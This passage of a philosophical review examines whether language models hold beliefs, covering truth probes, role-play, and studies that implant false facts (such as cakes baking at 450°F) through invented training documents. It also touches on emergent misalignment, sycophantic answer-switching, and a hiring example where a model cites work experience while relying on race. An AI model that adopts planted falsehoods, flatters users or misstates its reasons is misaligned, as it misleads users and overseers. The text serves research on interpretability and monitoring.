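The argument applies even if the model has learned a world model. If a simplified and partly false picture of the world predicted the text best, a model that learned that picture would have met its training objective.

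In reply to a related argument, Herrmann and Levinstein note that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, not for knowing the truth, yet people often track the truth as a means to that end. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this, because they allow that a text-only model's states may often be true and deny only that truth is the states' purpose. But a means can have its own standard of correctness, as a heart is defective if it doesn't pump. If a state helped to predict text because it tracked the facts, as Coelho Mollo and Millière think can happen in limited domains, then it seems defective when it gets the facts wrong. The second premise is therefore too strong, though a base model may have few states of this kind.

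Later training can add truth as a standard more directly. Hofweber and colleagues think that a model's states can become beliefs if human raters reward truthful answers, or if a camera makes the model responsive to what is in front of it. Raters can be mistaken and a camera shows only how things look, but human teachers and eyes have the same limits, so these limits can't be a reason to deny belief to models alone.

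They also suggest that training on text chosen for its truth could be enough, while training on text that merely happens to be true would not. Suppose two developers train identical networks on the same encyclopedia, one because it is accurate and the other because it is free. Oddly, only the first network could then have beliefs, although both would give the same answers. Someone who thinks that belief depends on function may accept this, but a dispositionalist or an interpretationist has no reason to.

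### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief can predict a model's answers to many different questions. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 separate outputs: a probability, two judgements in broad categories, and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

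Twelve of the decisions put the same choices in three ways: as a bet, as the costs of two kinds of error, and as a probability above which to say yes. A bet that wins r points if the event happens and loses one point otherwise is worth taking, on average, if the degree of belief z satisfies:

z > 1 / (r + 1)

A model with a degree of belief of 25% should therefore accept a bet that wins four points, where the threshold is 20%, and refuse one that wins two, where the threshold is 33%. It should make the corresponding choices when a question describes how bad the errors would be instead of offering a bet.

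Smolin and Wilder inferred z for each new case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For each yes-or-no decision they assumed a simple relationship:

log [P(yes) / P(no)] = α + β log [z / (1 − z)]

β has to be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without a restriction of this kind, a single number could in principle encode almost any behaviour.

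For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. They still worked well when Smolin and Wilder held out one of the three domains, or one of the three ways of putting the choice, fitted the relationship on the other two, and tested it on the one held out. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive performance above chance. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher degree of belief to say yes when the question was about a bet. Such effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models examined for this.

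This is good evidence of belief on an interpretationist theory, and fairly good evidence on a dispositional one. But it covers only single decisions about one yes-or-no question, and the "actions" were all written answers. The method also tests consistency more than truth, so a model with firm but mistaken views about kidney disease could do just as well. Smolin and Wilder did not look for a matching state inside the models, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

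### Paris against New York

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, examined models' internal states instead. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of France?", often adding a false claim that it was New York, and had the models reason in writing before answering. They then copied internal states from the reasoning into separate runs of the same model, where each copied state replaced the one for "x" in the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to write about Paris, they counted that state as encoding Paris.

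Their measure, "belief dominance", is the share of the states examined that encode a given answer. The table shows the median dominance of the true answer minus that of the false one, for 300 factual questions of this kind:

| Added to the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral remark, such as "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim | −0.35 | 0.21 |
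| The false claim, and an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

To test whether these states affected the answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues strengthened the state for the answer that a model had not chosen. Across both models and two kinds of task, this shifted the balance toward that answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, where chance is 50%. These figures count any shift toward that answer, even if the model's choice stayed the same.

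The models could also partly report these states. After 30 labelled examples, they classified an answer's dominance as low, middle or high with 42% to 54% accuracy on the factual questions, compared with 33% for guessing. Each model predicted its own states better than the other model's, so it wasn't relying only on the wording of the questions.

The results are good evidence that these states influence the models' answers, but weaker evidence that the states are beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation that guides the response, whether or not the model holds it true. A state that makes the model write about New York could encode just the city, or the proposition that the user thinks New York is the capital. The last row of the table makes this a serious problem, because a model that obeys an instruction to trust the user may only be supposing that the capital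 is New York, and the measure can't distinguish a supposition from a change of mind. A follow-up question outside the exercise, such as where to send a letter to the French president, would help separate the two.

### Who the believer would be

When a chatbot plays the quiz contestant, "Sydney" may be the contestant's opinion rather than the chatbot's. Shanahan and colleagues extend this to everything a base model writes, and call it "role-play all the way down". Suppose a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues think the model doesn't literally believe this, but is playing a helpful person who believes what a knowledgeable person would have believed in 2018.

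They support this picture with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers questions about it and finally names it. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the same answers, so it had never settled on one object. Shanahan and colleagues add that the chatbot could easily commit to an object by writing it down out of the user's sight, as models that reason before answering now can. Regenerating an answer also helps distinguish two sources of falsehood. A model that is making things up will give very different answers each time, whereas one with wrong information in its weights will tend to repeat the same mistake.

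But a character can sound knowledgeable only if someone knows the facts. An actor playing a doctor can rely on a scriptwriter, but the network has to produce the character's lines itself, so it must at least store the information that France won the World Cup in 2018. Role-play may explain why the network doesn't assert this on its own behalf, but it doesn't explain why the stored information would fall short of belief. Shanahan and colleagues also limit their argument to base models, and say that the distinction between the network and its characters may start to break down after further training.

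In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the main candidates for what holds the beliefs when we talk to a language model. Chalmers rejects the network, partly because it behaves so differently in different conversations. He also rejects the hardware, because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California while each machine handles many other conversations. Another candidate is the network as it runs in one conversation, which philosophers call a virtual instance. But a company can switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers the thread, the series of instances that continue one conversation. The abstract on the Simons Foundation's page for *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes these interlocutors as virtual entities with quasi-beliefs. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's comparison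 of them to an online shopping cart, which is real although it runs on machines around the world.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only a transcript and similar weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for a lasting believer. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention also draws on vectors the model computed for earlier tokens. In one experiment, a model writing a rhyme for "grab it" had a state for "rabbit" before it began the line, and this state guided the words that led up to the rhyme. A different model taking over mid-line would have to compute its own states from the transcript, and might choose "habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the virtual instance to the thread. The weights and the transcript already determine the earlier vectors, so Birch could answer that the vectors add no information. But if belief depends on what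 a state does, it still matters that the "rabbit" state guides the words.

They also take seriously the idea that the believer is a character. In a small experiment, they led a model to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine", then edited only the vectors it had stored for its own earlier words. The model gave this description in all ten trials before the edit and called itself a "language model" in all ten afterwards. This suggests that a character persists partly through stored states that researchers can identify. But a new character in the same conversation starts with access to everything the previous one represented, which makes it look more like a change of personality than a new believer.

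Smolin and Wilder offer a way to compare some of these candidates. They had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each passage of reasoning. About half of the variation within a case came from differences between the passages. Answers that followed one passage still helped to predict answers that followed another, though usually less well. So a model's answer about who the werewolf is belongs partly to a particular conversation, while "Paris is the capital of France" could belong equally well to the network, since nearly every conversation would draw on it.

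The quiz contestant is a harder case. If the character is the believer, the contestant really believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the virtual instance is the believer, it may believe that the capital is Canberra and only be pretending. To find out which description fits better, researchers could check whether the model still represents Canberra as the capital while it plays the contestant, and whether that representation still guides anything it does, such as booking a flight for the user.

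## What each account of meaning implies for reading a model's beliefs

A company that uses a language model to interview job candidates will want to know why the model recommends some and rejects others. The model can write out reasons, but Herrmann and Levinstein warn that these may have little to do with how it reached its recommendation. It might rely on a candidate's race but cite work experience. Having the model reason in writing first doesn't remove the problem because, as Chalmers notes, written reasoning often misstates or leaves out what influenced the answer. Researchers therefore want to check a model's words against its activations.

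Researchers who interpret an activation as "the model takes this sentence to be false" need an account of what gives the activation that content. Chalmers finds that many philosophical theories of mental content rely on information or use. Harding's first two conditions for representation concern the same two things. Training a probe relies on information, and editing a state relies on use. Theories increasingly combine the two because information explains perception better than it explains a concept like democracy, while use often leaves several interpretations open.

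### Truth directions

To make a truth probe, researchers train a probe on sentences they have labelled true or false. The weights of a linear probe pick out a direction, and sentences whose states lie further along it get a higher probability of being true. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark studied such directions in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), using simple sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". One of their methods finds the direction by subtraction:

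truth direction = average state for true sentences − average state for false sentences

If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0), and only the first number in a state would indicate whether the sentence is true. Marks and Tegmark also intervened on the states and concluded that large enough models compute whether such sentences are true and represent the result linearly.

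A probe can do very well on sentences like these without detecting truth. In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier probes failed on negated sentences. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences about where cities are, then tested them on negated versions. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random true sentence scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In layers 4 to 10, the probes scored nearly 1 on the original sentences but about 0 on the negated ones, which means they ranked false sentences above true ones almost every time.

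A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would behave in this way:

| Sentence | True? | Do the city and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |

The top two rows can't be used to distinguish truth from matching, and the probes were trained only on sentences like those. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of sentence. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early layers reflect surface features and that the model computes truth in later layers.

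### Looking for consistency instead of labels

Labels are a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know what a model thinks about questions people can't answer. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2022. It uses the fact that exactly one of a sentence and its negation is true. The probe gives a probability p(x+) to the sentence and p(x−) to its negation, and training reduces this quantity over many pairs:

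loss = (p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The part before the plus sign is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the other part adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. If a probe gives 0.9 to a sentence and 0.3 to its negation, the loss is (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.3², or 0.13:

| p(x+) | p(x−) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
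| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss but opposite verdicts, so training cannot determine which end of the direction stands for truth. Similarly, the wiring of an electronic gate doesn't determine whether it computes "and" or "or". A few questions with known answers, or evidence about which sentences the model acts on, can settle which end stands for truth.

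A worse problem is that many properties besides truth are consistent. A probe could give 1 to a sentence about a city and 0 to its negation if the city's name begins with a vowel, and do the reverse otherwise. "Athens is in Greece" would get 1 and its negation 0, while "Paris is in France" would get 0 and its negation 1. The loss would be zero for both pairs. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made this objection in 2023 and showed that it matters in practice. When they added a randomly chosen irrelevant word to each question, probes trained without labels often sorted the questions by that word. When the text included a character's opinion, the probes sometimes tracked that opinion.

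In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) retested the method on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The method usually labelled questions better than chance when nothing came before them. After a long conversation, it usually did worse than chance on questions about the conversation's topic, and it wasn't reliable even on basic science questions.

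### How far truth directions generalise

If a model had a single truth direction, a probe trained on one task should work on another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that this mostly fails. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, meaning their directions were more than 60 degrees apart. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reported a more encouraging result. The direction for affirmative sentences and the direction for sentences in general became more alike as models became more capable.

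Probes can also fail on harder versions of the claims they were trained on. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". On lists of five cities, it scored only 0.57. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82 on them, so the model held some information about truth that the first probe's direction did not capture. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual sentence also produced a truth direction almost at right angles to the original one. The researchers tested only small models, with 2 to 9 billion weights.

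In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. These probes failed, scoring about 0.55, on sycophancy, where a model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. But a probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, so a general direction may exist even when a probe trained on one kind of data fails to transfer to another.

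Ying and colleagues also found that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer, because it gives weight to thousands of dimensions in which the model's states hardly vary. When they reweighted the dimensions by how much the states vary, similarity predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98 instead of 0.56. This weakens the evidence from near-right angles between probes, but not the evidence from probes that fail to transfer.

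In another test, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest and labeled its true statements as lies, because those statements broke the user's instructions. A probe that detected literal truth should then score close to 0, and one that detected whether the model was following instructions should score close to 1. Most of the probes scored about 0.55, which matches neither prediction.

Lampinen and colleagues found that a truth direction can reverse within a single conversation. When they told the model that it was "opposite day", the false answers moved to the "true" end. To make the direction more robust, they added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data. They then replayed a conversation in which the model comes to describe itself as a god with knowledge of chakras. The probe still worked on basic science but reversed on questions about chakras. The model's accuracy on the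 chakra questions also fell, from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts was still 95%.

In an invented argument between two copies of the model about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the model switched sides. Clearly labelled science fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is adapting to a role rather than changing its beliefs. If so, the probe was measuring something like "true according to whoever is speaking", which would also fit the quiz contestant's view that Sydney is the capital.

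### Implanting false facts

It is easier to judge a probe when researchers know which belief to expect. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give Llama 3.3 70B 24 false beliefs. Some were plausible, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers compared three methods:

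- stating the fact persuasively in the model's instructions
- editing the weights that connect a subject with a fact about it
- training the model on 40,000 invented documents that agreed with the fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages

One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would use this claim by asking it for the code for a smart oven, or for an estimate of a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how long ovens last at a given temperature. They tested whether the model would stick to the claim by having another model argue against it for four turns. They also asked the model to find what was false in a text that contained the claim.

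Models trained on the documents generally passed these tests, except on the most absurd facts, and even tried to persuade their opponents. Editing the weights mostly failed. Models given the fact only in their instructions used it in related tasks but often abandoned it under pressure. Yet for these models, a standard truth probe still tended to classify the false fact as true and the real one as false. A probe can therefore classify a claim as true even if the model abandons it when challenged.

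Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test with linear probes. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 other facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probes classified most of the false facts as false. But among the false facts implanted with documents, they classified as true all the invented events from after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five from shortly before.

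Where the stricter probes succeeded, they may have detected traces of the odd documents the model was trained on rather than disbelief. The probes relied partly on features that represent hypothetical scenarios and how normal a text is, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. A model could store such traces and still believe the facts it learned from those documents.

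Some of the implanted beliefs were also inconsistent. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it. It would be inaccurate to record simply that this model believes the law or that it doesn't.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a LessWrong post, argues that current tests cannot distinguish a model that believes something from one that is pretending to. Slocum and colleagues have a partial answer. A model they told to pretend that a false fact was true did badly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas the models they trained on documents did not. But training could also teach a model to play a character who stubbornly maintains the belief. The post suggests testing harmful beliefs, which a model might refuse to act out, but concedes that this doesn't always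 work.

### Playing Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each, they wrote 120 false claims that the person would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

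They scaled their truth probes so that 0 was the average for false sentences and 1 the average for true ones. To test the model's commitment, they had it assert a claim and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

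| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on 300 answers, the models identified themselves as their character 98% of the time, but the probe score for the character's false beliefs barely changed. The models defended true claims 64.9% of the time and the character's false beliefs 14.2% of the time, often backing down while staying in character. This is good evidence that a model can play Darwin convincingly without adopting Darwin's mistaken beliefs.

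The longer training first used a written description of the character's voice and worldview, then the model's own reflections in character. The resulting model defended Darwin's errors about as persistently as the misaligned models defended theirs, but its probe score changed less. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the 0.28 is for claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, whose scores rose the most, while the behavioural rates for misaligned models cover all the topics tested.

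Probe scores also correlated with behaviour for individual claims, though only weakly (0.21). Claims with low scores were defended about 7% of the time and claims with high scores about 27%. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

### One probe reading on four accounts

Suppose a probe of a chatbot's internal states separates true sentences from false ones, and a researcher concludes that the direction the probe found means "true." Whether that follows depends on what gives an internal state its content.

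Someone who thinks the model has learned only form will say that a truth direction tracks a property of text. Lampinen and colleagues mention work by Ravfogel and colleagues that shows how this could happen. In simplified experiments, a truth direction developed because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Such a direction might help predict what the model will print, but on this account it is no reason to attribute beliefs to the model. The direction is also likely to fail where the patterns of text don't match the truth, so the obvious test is to compare true but surprising sentences with familiar falsehoods. This account is harder to apply to current chatbots, whose training wasn't limited to form.

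On a conceptual role account, a state that marks a sentence as true has to guide the model's inferences as acceptance would. The evidence that truth directions do this is thin. Ying and colleagues pushed the states of Llama 3.1 8B along several truth directions as it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured how much this changed the following quantity:

log [P(correct answer) / P(incorrect answer)]

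Directions specific to one kind of data raised the probability of the correct answer relative to the incorrect one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. So a direction that detects truth across many topics may not be one the model uses when it answers. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

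A conceptual role can also change when something else in the network changes. Sturgeon and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 between the truth directions before and after emergent misalignment, so they trained a new probe for each retrained model. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same edit to a state could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. On a holistic theory, every change to the later layers alters what the direction means. If meaning requires only similar roles, it can survive small changes, but researchers still have to check the role again after further training and late in a conversation.

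On the history-of-use account, activations alone cannot determine content, because identical networks on Earth and Twin Earth could represent different liquids. Chalmers suggests also giving the interpreter facts about the environment. Alternatively, the interpreter can attribute only content that depends on what is inside the system, replacing "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". Such content is usually enough to predict what the system will do, but not to identify which liquid its belief is about.

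A word's history also helps in interpreting implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues' documents describe an invented world in which cakes bake at 450°F, but the word "cake" in those documents comes from people who talk about real cakes. If the model has acquired a belief, it is a false belief about real cakes, not a true one about the invented world. A version of the account that appeals to selection would also require researchers to find out whether training rewarded truth or only raters' approval.

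An interpretationist treats the probe as one piece of evidence among many, and its weight depends on the version of the theory. Chalmers contrasts Donald Davidson, who allowed only behaviour as evidence when working out a stranger's beliefs from scratch, with David Lewis, who allowed every physical fact. A probe matters on Davidson's version only if it helps to predict what the model does, whereas on Lewis's it can be evidence in its own right. Smolin and Wilder predicted many of a model's answers from one hidden degree of belief, so a useful next step would be to test whether adding a probe's score improves those predictions.

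| Account | What "this direction means true" amounts to | Test it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Form only | The direction tracks a property of text | Compare surprising truths with familiar falsehoods, and see whether the score predicts output |
| Conceptual role | The model accepts the sentences at that end of the direction | Edit the state, check conclusions on other topics, and repeat after further training |
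| History of use | The state has a content fixed partly by where the words came from and what training selected | Examine the training text and rewards along with the activations |
| Interpretive | The reading is a clue to whichever beliefs best explain the system | See whether the reading improves predictions across many questions and actions |

The tests can give different results for the same model. A chatbot whose instructions contain a false baking temperature writes oven code that uses it, so the chatbot passes part of the conceptual role test. If the chatbot also drops that figure when someone argues against it, an interpretationist would do better to say that it supposes the figure is correct rather than believes it.

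### From concepts to whole attitudes

Even a perfect truth probe would classify only the sentences that someone thought to test. Chalmers sets a more ambitious goal, "thought logging", which is to continuously list a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a degree of belief of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. An ideal log would also record the reasons for each attitude.

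A list of active concepts is not enough to tell us what a model believes. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew the complete proposition, the model could be representing it as a goal, a prediction or a supposition, and a safety researcher would respond very differently to each.

Current methods recover some of the pieces. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes a model's internal state using a few active features from a very large set. Chalmers discusses one for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million features, about 100 of which were active at a time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model talk about the bridge constantly. But a list of features doesn't show how concepts combine. Feng and colleagues made some progress on this with probes that find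 the names and countries in a text and then match them, recovering propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Their method works only for kinds of proposition that the researchers chose in advance.

Researchers have also edited models directly, and the results show that an apparent belief can be partial. After one edit, a model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advised people who wanted to see it to fly there. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower", although a person who believed the tower was in Rome could easily do so.

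A log entry such as "believes, to degree 0.8, that Greg lives in Italy" would require one method for identifying the proposition and another for identifying the attitude. Truth probes are the obvious candidates for identifying the attitude, but they can't yet reliably distinguish between a model believing a claim and only acting as if it were true. They also can't identify goals.

### Whether prediction and steering need a theory of content

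A network's weights and inputs determine the probability of everything it will print, so an engineer could object that nobody needs to mention beliefs to predict or control it. Chalmers accepts that an explanation based on weights and inputs may predict better. But it would be too complicated for people to follow, would not give the system's reasons, and would miss generalisations that cover many different computations. For example, "it wants to win and thinks this move wins" can be true of two chess programs that share no code.

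If a probe reliably predicts when a model is about to produce faulty code, a company can use it for that task without deciding what the probe's direction means. Using the probe on new cases is harder, because someone has to decide which readings there would be mistakes.

In their sycophancy test, for example, Ying and colleagues asked a model a science question, then asked it again after adding that the user had a relevant doctorate and favoured a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the switch as a lie, because they took the original answer to be the model's belief. But an expert's opinion is evidence, and a person who changed their answer after hearing it might have changed their mind. If the model had done the same, a probe that classified the new answer as true would be right about the model's belief, but the test would score the probe as wrong. Asking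 the model to use the answer in a later task, where the user's approval was not at stake, would help distinguish lies from changes of mind.
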